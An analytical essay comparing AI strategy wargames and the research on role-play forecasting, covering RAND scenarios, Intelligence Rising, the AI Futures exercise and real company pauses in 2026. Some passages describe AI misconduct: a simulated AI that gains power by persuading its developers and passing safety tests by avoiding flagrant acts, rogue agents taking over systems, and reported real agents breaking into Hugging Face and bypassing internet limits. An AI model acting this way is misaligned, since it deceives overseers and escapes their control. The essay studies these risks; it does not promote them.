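*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the scenario that comes closest to a race. Players first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have already reached AGI and asked the government for direct support.

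The players disagreed about what to do, mainly because they disagreed about what AGI would bring. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a decisive advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players often proposed investing in American AI and relaxing energy regulations, and some options would have given laboratories access to classified data. But players who worried more about AI's threat to humanity than about falling behind China were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

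This supports one explanation for the races in Intelligence Rising, that teams race because they think coming second would be a disaster. It also suggests that players won't all think this if the game leaves open how bad coming second would be. Intelligence Rising's rules partly settled that question, since a team could win by safely developing a transformative technology.

### Whom to blame, and whether to work with China

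*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another Infinite Potential scenario, in which the players did not know at first who had attacked them. A cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports described similar attacks around the world. A week later in the story, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories.

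The players' policy towards China depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do about China |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

Players thought these responses were incompatible, so they wanted a much faster way to identify an attacker. They also looked for steps that would help no matter who was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. If they couldn't tell whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive action. Players of Intelligence Rising had reasoned similarly when they attacked a rival before it could deploy RTAI.

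Of the 50 players in the four groups, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of officials, while nine of the 12 players in another were junior analysts. All four groups argued about who was responsible, so this result probably doesn't depend on the players' seniority. But the game's design accounts for some of the agreement, because the facilitators had invited every group to discuss the question and the players worked from courses of action that their fictional staffs presented.

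RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games of another scenario, in which China was the attacker from the start. China spread propaganda that exploited American anger about AI safety and lost jobs, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players again struggled to establish responsibility in time to act, partly because it was hard to tell a genuine protest from a foreign operation. They concluded that the propaganda worked because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because it was convincing. RAND had written the campaign and its effects into the scenario, so this conclusion is the players' judgement about the American public. Opinion researchers could test it as a hypothesis, but a group of former officials, academics and law students can't confirm it.

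### The race at home

Players in the economic games also faced pressure to keep up with China, but it came from inside the United States. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* draws on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs faster than retraining programmes or unemployment systems could respond. They also expected income tax revenue to fall just as the public needed more help.

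Adopting AI faster to keep up with China could make this unrest worse, but if the United States slowed down, it could lose economic and political ground. The players found no easy answer. They also worried that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight, which fits Intelligence Rising, where American companies often hid their actions from their own government. But the government players in Intelligence Rising usually responded to harm after it had happened, whereas RAND asked its players to think about mass unemployment for two hours. RAND's games therefore show that people recognize the problem when asked to consider it, but not whether a government busy with elections and foreign rivals would give it the same attention.

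To produce these findings, RAND had note-takers fill in a standard template, combined their notes with an internal AI tool, and then checked the result. This makes it possible to compare 26 discussions, but a summary of players' worries contains less information than a record of each group's decisions.

The other two reports from 2026 are broader. RAND's 26 loss-of-control games included scenarios called Remote Control, European Energy, and Business and Civil Society, as well as the cyber surprise and the Korean energy crisis. A separate RAND report covers 17 games, played between October 2025 and February 2026, that took place in Europe or had European scenarios. The players identified the capabilities and plans Europe would need if AI caused harm there. That gives Europeans far more to do than the European team had in The Endgame, but it removes that team's problem of getting Washington,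 Beijing and the companies to pay attention.

The six reports list 86 games in total, but the number of distinct games is probably lower. The two reports that list 26 games each may count some of the same ones, because both include the Business and Civil Society scenario and their dates overlap. A European Energy game could also appear in both the loss-of-control report and the European one.

### What a game with one side can show

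In Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and the societal warfare games, RAND scripted China's actions, so no player could respond to a proposal on Beijing's behalf.

Suppose a group in Robot Insurgency blames China in the first turn and sends warships towards Taiwan. In the second turn it discovers that a rogue AI was responsible and asks China for help. If someone were playing the Chinese president, she would have spent the past week preparing for war. She might refuse to help, demand that the ships leave first, or suspect that the story about a rogue AI was a trick. In RAND's version the group can recommend cooperation without facing any of these reactions, so its mistake in the first turn has few consequences.

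For the same reason, counting what one side recommends doesn't show how often both sides would cooperate. Suppose 60 per cent of groups playing Washington would choose to slow AI development, as would 60 per cent of groups playing Beijing. If they decided independently, both would slow down in only 36 per cent of games (0.6 × 0.6). If each insisted that the other slow down first, neither ever would. If the second government always followed the first, both would slow down in 60 per cent of games. A game that seats only Washington could at best measure the American 60 per cent, which is compatible with all three results.

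One-sided games have advantages too. Every group receives the same news at the same point, so organisers can compare how different people respond to it. A dozen players can also spend two hours arguing about one government's decision, whereas in Intelligence Rising the two or three people playing the United States have to decide while negotiating with everyone else. A one-sided game is therefore the better choice for finding out what information officials would ask for, which legal powers they think they lack and where they disagree.

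An organiser who wants some of both could put one person who knows Chinese politics in a separate room, with the power to accept, refuse or ignore each American proposal. Game Control would then need several versions of the second turn, including one in which China has already responded to American warships.

### Two games that reversed who wanted to pause

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, players take the roles of rival governments, laboratories and the AI. Adler explains that AI abilities grow at the pace forecast in AI 2027, with AI systems helping to build better ones. The facilitator therefore sets how fast AI will improve unless the players stop it, so the exercise can't show whether real progress will be that fast.

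One player took part in two runs with almost opposite endings. The first resembled a scenario called Plan A, in which the US government is more competent and more alarmed about AI than the designers expect it to be in reality. The US led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second run, "Optimal China", the Chinese government had these qualities instead, and considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The laboratories and other players behaved as people expect them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

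The player attributed the difference to bargaining power, because the United States had more computing power and international influence. If talks failed, the United States could probably win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover. China would probably lose it, so it would accept almost any American offer that gave it a share of the future. When China proposed the deal instead, it had little to offer that a determined United States wanted. It couldn't even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its counterproposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

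Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought China could have played more boldly and pushed for a deal earlier. But the scenario began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to do so.

The two runs are good evidence that it matters which government wants to pause. But they are only two games, and more than the US government's attitude could have changed between them. The AI's player draws its goals at random, and in the second game the AI was very power-seeking, though some ethical limits restrained it. China might not have been defeated if the AI had been more cooperative. The first result also doesn't show how likely an American government is to want a pause, since the designers made it want one.

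### How the AIs won

The AI in the second game gained power largely through persuasion, starting before it was superhumanly persuasive. Once AI was good enough, every important player needed AI advisers to keep up, and the AIs used conflicts between the humans to advance their own goals. The player thought afterwards that persuasion could make even an obedient AI dangerous. An AI could faithfully follow its specification, the document in which its developers set out how it should behave, and still influence those developers until they rewrote it to match what the AI wanted.

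The laboratories' safety tests did not reveal the AI's desire for power because they mainly looked for flagrantly bad actions, which this AI would not have taken anyway. A designer can use this realistic weakness in a private report by telling the laboratory truthfully that the model passed every test. The AI also persuaded people easily, but this is less certain evidence because the player doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the exercises.

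One of the AIs' goals was to follow their specification, and the group used OpenAI's real one. It put principles such as human rights first and the system prompt (an operator's standing instructions to an AI) second. When a power struggle broke out within an American laboratory, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write that prompt. AIs with different prompts also came into conflict.

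The game tried to represent thousands or millions of AIs with different goals, but a few groups dominated. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres made up about 20 per cent of the world's AI population at the start and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest groups controlled roughly 90 per cent of the world's computing power and money. If real computing power stays that concentrated, one AI player for each leading laboratory should be enough.

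Conventional missile strikes also destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan more important, because each month of its chip production was a larger share of what was left. For example, if the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan produces 3 a month, a month's production equals 3 per cent of the total, but 10 per cent if strikes destroy 70 units. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, Taiwan seldom decided a game.

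The accounts give few details about individual players, partly because at least one session used the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what was said but not who said it or who took part. The rule makes it easier for officials and laboratory staff to join, but readers can't tell whether the person playing China had ever worked on China.

The Warsaw game for animal advocates, which grew out of the same exercise, supports a narrower finding. Great-power moves and food shortages repeatedly overrode the advocates' efforts, and mass protests struggled against political crackdowns and governments' fear of unrest. Advocacy groups and other actors without authority over AI had also made little difference in Intelligence Rising. However, the organisers had borrowed a game built around the AI race, so its design favoured the race over animal issues from the start.

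### War in The Endgame

In the Berkeley playtest of The Endgame, the United States and China went to war early, even though the game lasted only three rounds. The game had no resource system, so going to war didn't force either side to train fewer models or hire fewer researchers. The war may therefore reflect the lack of this trade-off as much as how the players expected Washington and Beijing to act.

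One person who had played both The Endgame, which took an hour and a half, and an AI Futures exercise, which took more than six hours, thought they had learned about as much from each. In both games, this player wished the rulings on creative strategies were more trustworthy and not limited by how much time the game master had to think. A longer game doesn't solve this problem by itself.

Phoenix did not plan to run the game again after the conference, so there may never be enough runs to show whether other groups would usually go to war too.

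### How the games compare

| Game | Rival seats | Hidden information | Runs | Racing or cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | People played both governments and the companies | Secret research, policies and treaty violations | 43 | Companies almost always raced when research was public; treaties were rare and usually broken |
| Two Moonshots | RAND scripted China and the American company | Whether either side's claims about AGI were true | 6 | Players split between racing and an understanding with China |
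| Robot Insurgency | RAND scripted China and the AI | Who carried out the attack, until the second turn | 4 | Players would fight China or work with it, depending on whom they blamed |
| Societal warfare games | RAND scripted China | Who was behind the unrest | 7 | Players looked to allies for help against China |
| RAND's economic games | RAND wrote the crisis in advance | How severe the disruption would become | 26 | Players saw dangers in both keeping pace with China and slowing down |
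| AI Futures exercise | People played governments, laboratories and the AI | The AI's goals | A few with public accounts | An American-led pause succeeded; a Chinese attempt failed |
| The Endgame | People played both governments, the companies and the AI | No private briefs described | One with a public account | The United States and China fought early |

The clearest finding shared by the games is that fear of a rival's lead makes slowing down hard. This fear appeared among competing teams in Intelligence Rising, among officials advising a president in Two Moonshots, and in the economic games, where nobody was competing. A single rule is unlikely to have produced it in all three, although each scenario described China as a rival.

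They also show that players need to know what others are doing. Treaties in Intelligence Rising failed because players secretly violated them, RAND's players couldn't decide on a response until they knew who had attacked, and the laboratories in the AI Futures exercise trusted tests that missed the danger. A simple way to study this is to give two groups the same crisis but only one of them a reliable inspection report.

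The games differ most on whether cooperation can work. Agreements usually failed in Intelligence Rising, while the pause in the first AI Futures run succeeded easily. The design could explain much of this difference. Under the Plan A brief, the most powerful government wanted a pause from the start, whereas teams in Intelligence Rising had to discover that they wanted one, often with only a turn left. Pausing before the most advanced AI was developed also often prevented a catastrophe in Intelligence Rising, so the games are consistent on that point.

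The games also disagree about China, and their design may explain nearly all of the difference. In Intelligence Rising, where mostly Western players imagined how China would act, it tended to be cautious about safety. In "Optimal China" it was cautious because the scenario required it, and in the societal warfare games it attacked American infrastructure because RAND wrote that into the script. None of these results shows how Chinese officials would behave.

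## How far can the findings be trusted?

AI wargames are fairly good evidence of how people behave under a particular set of rules, but much weaker evidence of how a real AI race would go. A critic can object that the rules created the race, that the people who reported the results also designed the game, and that players with nothing to lose take risks a real president would avoid. All three objections have some merit, but they weaken some findings more than others.

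### Did the rules create the race?

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call Intelligence Rising "implicitly zero sum, not explicitly". It isn't strictly zero-sum, because all the teams can lose together. But a team gets no credit under the rules when a rival succeeds safely, so a player who wants to win has to count that as a defeat.

An invented example shows how much this matters. A team has built RTAI, and its system has a 60 per cent chance of being safe if the team deploys it now. One more turn of testing would raise that to 90 per cent. But a rival may deploy first, with probability q, and the rival's system also has a 60 per cent chance of being safe. Assume that the first deployment settles the game. Count the team's own safe success as 1, a catastrophe as 0 and the rival's safe success as v. Then:

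Value of deploying now = 0.6

Value of waiting = (1 − q) × 0.9 + q × 0.6 × v

| What a rival's safe success is worth to the team | Waiting is better if the chance that the rival deploys first is below |
|---|---|
| Nothing (v = 0) | 33% |
| Half as much as its own (v = 0.5) | 50% |
| As much as its own (v = 1) | 100% |

A team's refusal to wait is weak evidence that its players don't care about safety, because the scoring can make even a careful player hurry. For example, a team that thinks its rival has a 40 per cent chance of deploying first should hurry if the rival's success is worth nothing to it, but wait if that success is worth half as much as its own.

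The rules also let companies outpace passive governments by design, so only the governments' response could count as a finding. Government players often struggled to invent effective regulations, but this too may depend on the rules. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on research into how to govern advanced AI, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded the games that used it from their study. Comparing the two versions could show whether governments did better with a list of policies to choose from. If they did, the results of the original games partly reflected players' lack of policy ideas.

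### What nobody told the players to do

The Chinese teams' joint planning and the refusal to delay RTAI are harder to dismiss than the race itself, because in both cases the players had a real alternative and didn't take it.

But players can be influenced without being instructed. The scoring gave them a reason not to delay, and the alliances may reflect their assumptions, accurate or not, about how Chinese companies relate to Beijing.

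Players' beliefs also limited what the games could explore. Many players objected to a future in which one company becomes rich enough to control what happens next. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that the East India Company once had similar dominance, and suggest that players may find such a future hard to imagine. If so, few players will prepare for it, and the games understate the danger.

Players' professions also affected what they focused on. Those with technical backgrounds concentrated on AI capabilities and breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to governance or markets. The same rules will therefore probably produce a different game with twelve engineers than with twelve diplomats.

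### The people who ran the games also reported them

The three facilitators had also helped design Intelligence Rising, and they acknowledge that this led them to push stories in particular directions, both openly and without meaning to. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they regularly discussed their games together, so their memories are not independent. One purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, which may make a catastrophe easier to remember than an uneventful ending.

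This problem affects some findings much more than others. A referee decides whether an attack destroys a data centre, but a player decides whether to order it:

| Finding | What mainly produced it |
|---|---|
| Chinese teams planned together | Players' choices |
| No team delayed RTAI over imminent safety concerns | Players' choices, under scoring that made waiting costly |
| The side that was behind often attacked | Players' choices, under the same scoring |
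| Global stability fell to 2 or 3 | Rules and rulings, in response to players' choices |
| War never improved the outcome | The facilitators' rulings |

The last finding may well be true, but the games provide little independent support for it. Three people who believed that war makes AI more dangerous would probably have ruled that way in every session.

The choice of players could also have biased the results, in either direction. Groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth, and many were already interested in AI strategy and risk. People who worry about AI may be more careful than the executives they play, in which case a real race would be worse. But they have also read a lot about AI races and may act out the story they expect. The published findings don't separate the four games run for AI companies from the rest, so readers can't tell whether the players in those games behaved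 differently.

### How much evidence is one game?

A game with twelve players is one observation, because the players react to one another. If one player persuades the other eleven to sign a treaty, their signatures are not independent evidence that people favor treaties.

More games help, but not always as much as their number suggests. Suppose, to simplify, that all 43 games of Intelligence Rising gave a team the chance to delay RTAI, that no team did, and that the games were independent of one another. The highest rate of delay reasonably compatible with that result is:

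1 − 0.05^(1/43) ≈ 7 per cent

If teams delayed in 7 per cent of such games, a run of 43 games without a delay would happen only about one time in twenty. Even if teams delayed in 95 per cent of games, a single game would pass without a delay one time in twenty, so one such game shows almost nothing about how often teams would delay.

The 43 games weren't fully independent, though, because the same three people refereed them. In the extreme case, where the referee's style alone determined whether a team delayed, there would in effect be only three observations, and the limit would rise to 63 per cent. The right limit is probably somewhere between that and the original figure. It also applies only to games with these rules and similar players, so it isn't an estimate of how often real laboratories would delay.

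### Players with nothing to lose

Players don't live with the consequences of a war they start in the game, so they could be bolder than the leaders they represent. After the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences megagame, one person said that it is easy to let your morals slide when you have material goals to achieve.

That is a single remark, and the RAND players of the 1950s became more cautious than their own published opinions, which suggests the opposite. The difference may come from what the players risk. A foreign service officer who spends a month playing in front of colleagues has a professional reputation to protect, while a student in a three-hour game has very little to lose. Nobody randomly assigned players to higher or lower stakes in either game, so the two cases can't show whether stakes explain the difference. It would be more useful to know whether people with nothing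 at stake can still reach the decisions that real parties to a conflict reach.

### Can role-play predict real decisions?

Supporters of role-play have striking anecdotes about its accuracy. *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* (2020) recounts how senior American officers used a role-play to test the bombing of North Vietnam. They found that limited bombing would fail and that not bombing would be better than limited or unlimited bombing. The president chose limited bombing, and it failed. In another case, executives at a New Zealand electricity company played the managers of rival companies in a new market. The results contradicted their beliefs so sharply that the executives ignored them, and a manager later said the role-play had "already foretold the future".

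Such successes are easy to pick out after the event. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, made a fairer test using six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. Most of the role-players were university students. Each adopted a role, read a description of the conflict and met the other parties. The group then negotiated until it reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within an hour or so, and matched its result to a list of possible decisions. Other people read about the same conflicts and predicted the decision without role-playing. Green also asked for predictions from 21 game theorists, who specialise in the mathematics of strategic choice.

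| Conflict | Role-players correct | Game theorists correct | Unaided judgement correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists seeking government support | 29% | 6% | 5% | 17% |
| A proposed commercial partnership | 75% | 31% | 5% | 33% |
| American football players' pay | 60% | 29% | 27% | 25% |
| A steelmaker's investment | 59% | 22% | 29% | 33% |
| A drug company and its customers | 76% | 84% | 34% | 20% |
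| Nurses' pay | 82% | 50% | 68% | 33% |
| Average | 64% | 37% | 28% | 27% |

The role-players did best in every conflict except the one about the drug company, where people played only the company's board and nobody represented the customers. So the method had its clearest advantage where opposing parties met.

The table also shows why it helps to repeat a game. In five of the six conflicts, most groups reached the real decision, though a large minority sometimes did not. An organiser who ran the football dispute once would have had a 40 per cent chance of getting the wrong answer, but one who ran it ten times and took the most common result would probably have been right.

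Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, extended the test to eight conflicts, five of them from the earlier research. Role-players were right in 62 per cent of 105 forecasts, game theorists in 31 per cent and students using their own judgement in 32 per cent. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, forecasters who systematically compared a conflict with similar past ones were right 45 per cent of the time. Experts who used no formal method were right about one time in three.

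Role-players might have done better simply because they thought harder about each side's position. In a study published in 2011, Green and Armstrong tested this by asking people to think themselves into the roles in nine conflicts without acting them out. Second-year students were right 33 per cent of the time, and the "experts", 27 students at a naval postgraduate school, were right 31 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given 28 per cent. When groups of students acted out the same conflicts, 60 per cent of their decisions matched the real ones.

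This is a problem for one-sided games such as RAND's Infinite Potential series, because their players have to imagine how Beijing will respond, which is close to the method that barely beat guessing. That result also supports giving the rival a seat, even if the only person available to play it isn't an expert on the country.

### From a pay dispute to an AI race

Other researchers have criticised Green's work, mainly for its treatment of game theory. According to a blog post, *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), Bolton challenged how Green tested game theory and argued that a designer needs game theory to set up a role-play. Only 21 of the 558 people Green invited made predictions. Five economics students rated the game theorists' explanations for signs that they had applied game theory, and the average score was 2.2 out of 10.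 The experiments may therefore show more about how busy specialists answer a questionnaire than about what game theory can do.

Green (2002) replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* that these concerns do not undermine his conclusion that role-play is the better forecasting method. Armstrong (2002) even argued in *Assessing Game Theory* that the design had favoured the game theorists. He noted that where people in conflicting roles interacted, the game theorists were right in 28 per cent of cases, no better than chance, while role-players were right in 61 per cent.

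There are several reasons to doubt that an accuracy of about 60 per cent would carry over to a crisis over advanced AI. For an AI wargame, whether it would carry over matters more than whether role-play beats game theory.

The participants chose from a short list of decisions that included the right answer. In the nurses' dispute, a group guessing at random had a one in three chance of being right. Nobody can write a complete list of possible decisions for an AI race, because a government might do something that no designer has thought of.

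Most of the conflicts were also of a familiar kind. Students who have never negotiated for nurses still know what a strike is, why hospitals fear one and roughly how pay disputes end, but they have no similar experience of a laboratory about to deploy a system more capable than its own engineers.

The people who wrote the descriptions may also have known how a conflict ended, which can influence which facts they included. Armstrong reduced this risk in the football dispute by using reports published before the negotiations began. An AI game avoids the problem because nobody knows the ending, but that also means nobody can yet check whether its description contains the right facts.

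The number of conflicts is also small. Green's first study contains 158 role-play forecasts, but they cover only six conflicts, and 83 of them are about the drug company. If role-players and game theorists were equally good, one group would still beat the other in at least five of six conflicts about 11 per cent of the time by chance. The later studies make luck a less likely explanation, though they reuse some of the conflicts.

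Finally, most of the experiments asked for one decision, while an AI race involves a long series of them. If a role-play had a 64 per cent chance of predicting each decision correctly, and its errors were independent, it would get four decisions in a row right only 17 per cent of the time (0.64⁴). Guessing, at 27 per cent per decision, would do so 0.5 per cent of the time. A game should therefore predict the next move in a crisis more reliably than it predicts how the race ends.

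A game that predicts the wrong outcome may still be useful. Only 29 per cent of the 14 groups playing the artists' protest reached the real decision, in which the government gave in to the artists' demands, but 13 reached either that decision or a similar one. A game might likewise get the details of an AI treaty wrong and still correctly predict that the parties will ask for inspections.

### A game designed as an experiment

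In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) show how organisers can vary one thing at a time. They gave 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, the same fictional crisis, set in 2026. Small Chinese militia vessels had gathered around an American aircraft carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. Each team advised the US president, whose priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

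The game had two moves:

1. Teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly told them that its accuracy was high or low, and that its crew had a lot of training or little.
2. Every team then learned that the weapon had malfunctioned and killed members of the Chinese militia. The researchers randomly assigned some teams a China that wanted to escalate and others a China that wanted to keep things as they were.

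The researchers assigned versions to teams at random, so they could attribute consistent differences between the groups to the version and not to the people in them. China's attitude affected what the human teams did, while the crew's training had no detectable effect. The weapon's accuracy also seemed to have an effect, but there were too few teams to be confident.

The drawback of this control was that a team's first move could not affect the second, so a team that had refused to use the weapon still learned that it had killed people. Nobody played China, so the game also had the limits of RAND's one-sided games.

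Lamparth and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, simulate teams in the same game. They found no statistically significant difference between GPT-3.5 and the experts in how often they chose 13 of the 21 available actions. For GPT-4, the number was eight. With so few human teams, however, the comparison could fairly easily miss real differences. If half of 21 teams choose an action, the true rate among such experts could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent.

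The models' discussions were much less human. The simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to, which the researchers called a "farcical harmony". Describing all the players as pacifists, or as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change the decisions.

These results describe models from 2023, and current models may behave quite differently. The general lesson that a model can choose the same actions as people without reaching them the same way has held up better. An organiser who wants to study how advisers argue would learn little from a group that always agrees.

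Realism remains hard to check in more recent games. In the National Security Institute's Arctic game of November 2025, NATO attachés and specialists on Russia judged how well ChatGPT had played Moscow. They recognised its mix of legal claims, media campaigns and deniable operations, but thought it calmer and more rational than the Kremlin. ChatGPT never made a direct nuclear threat, while Payne's AI players, under rules that rewarded escalation, used nuclear weapons in almost every game. The institute had given its AI a penalty for escalating, which probably explains some of the calm. Expert approval is also a weaker test than Green's comparison with real decisions, because experts can share a mistaken idea of what Moscow would do.

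### The pauses of 2026

Some real AI companies have slowed down when faced with choices a little like the one in Intelligence Rising. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

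OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to the Axios article *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It paused training again in September after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

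These decisions are evidence against the claim that competing companies will never slow down for safety. They don't contradict the narrower finding that no game team delayed RTAI, because the choices differ in important ways.

A team that holds back RTAI may lose the game to a rival that turn. OpenAI gave up a product launch, which can lose a company money and customers but doesn't give a competitor permanent control of the future. It still had a leading model to sell, since it had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In the earlier calculation, this means OpenAI loses much less by waiting, because it can still compete after a rival's next release.

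The companies also had stronger evidence of danger than players usually get. OpenAI's agents had attacked a real organisation, and the attack was publicly known. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator tells a team that its system might be unsafe, but the team usually has no comparable accident to point to. A real company must also consider regulators, its own staff and people who might sue, none of whom have seats in the game.

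The pauses of 2026 are closer to the games of Intelligence Rising in which players stopped development before reaching RTAI, often preventing a catastrophe. But the pauses were limited, and the industry as a whole did not stop. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later. A closer test of the game's finding would be how a company acts when it believes its next system will decide the race, suspects that the system is unsafe and expects a rival to deploy within weeks.

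The designers set the game's fast pace of AI progress before anyone played. That pace proved fairly accurate, which suggests that their technology tree was a lucky or well-informed guess, but it doesn't show that the players' decisions were realistic.

### A game can teach without predicting

Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed Intelligence Rising mainly for teaching. According to CSER, it lets decision-makers "stress-test their assumptions" about AI. A game can do this even if its story never comes true. For example, a minister might discover while playing that she doesn't know who could order a laboratory to shut down.

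A researcher can test a game's forecast by comparing it with what later happened. Testing whether the game teaches requires measuring what players know, believe or can do before and after it, preferably alongside a comparison group that spends the same amount of time reading a briefing. Without that group, the researcher can't tell whether players learned from the role-play or from the opening slides.

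The facilitators of Intelligence Rising believe their players learned a good deal. They saw people become more willing to discuss very large changes from AI, more aware of cybersecurity and computing power, and humbler about plans that depend on others cooperating. They describe these as impressions formed during games and immediately afterwards. They said a separate study by Mani and colleagues, still forthcoming in 2025, would measure the effects with surveys and interviews.

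The nearest published example is Ding's (2025) evaluation, in *AI Odyssey*, of a very different game, a board game that teaches families about AI. Ding tested players' knowledge before and after play, and also used surveys, interviews and recordings of the sessions. The results were encouraging, and organisers of AI wargames could borrow the method. But learning what AI is doesn't involve deciding whom to trust in a crisis, so the results can't show that officials leave a wargame better prepared.

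A questionnaire about beliefs also cannot show whether players have learned something true or false. Suppose officials put the chance that China would deploy an unsafe system first at 30 per cent before a game and 60 per cent afterwards. The game has changed their minds, but that is an improvement only if 60 per cent is closer to the truth. It is safer to test things with known answers, such as whether players know which agency can inspect a laboratory, or whether they ask for a second source before acting on a report of theft.

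A wargame that teaches false lessons could do harm by encouraging players to treat AI development as a race. Axios reports that even some people who think powerful AI can be developed safely worry that this view will push companies towards dangerous choices. In the calculation about deploying now or waiting, a team that values its rival's success at half its own should wait if it sees a 40 per cent chance of the rival deploying first, but hurry if it sees a 60 per cent chance. If a game persuades officials in Washington and Beijing that the other side will never wait, both may hurry when they would otherwise have waited. Facilitators can reduce this risk in the debrief by showing players the scoring and asking what they would have done if a rival's safe success had counted as a win.
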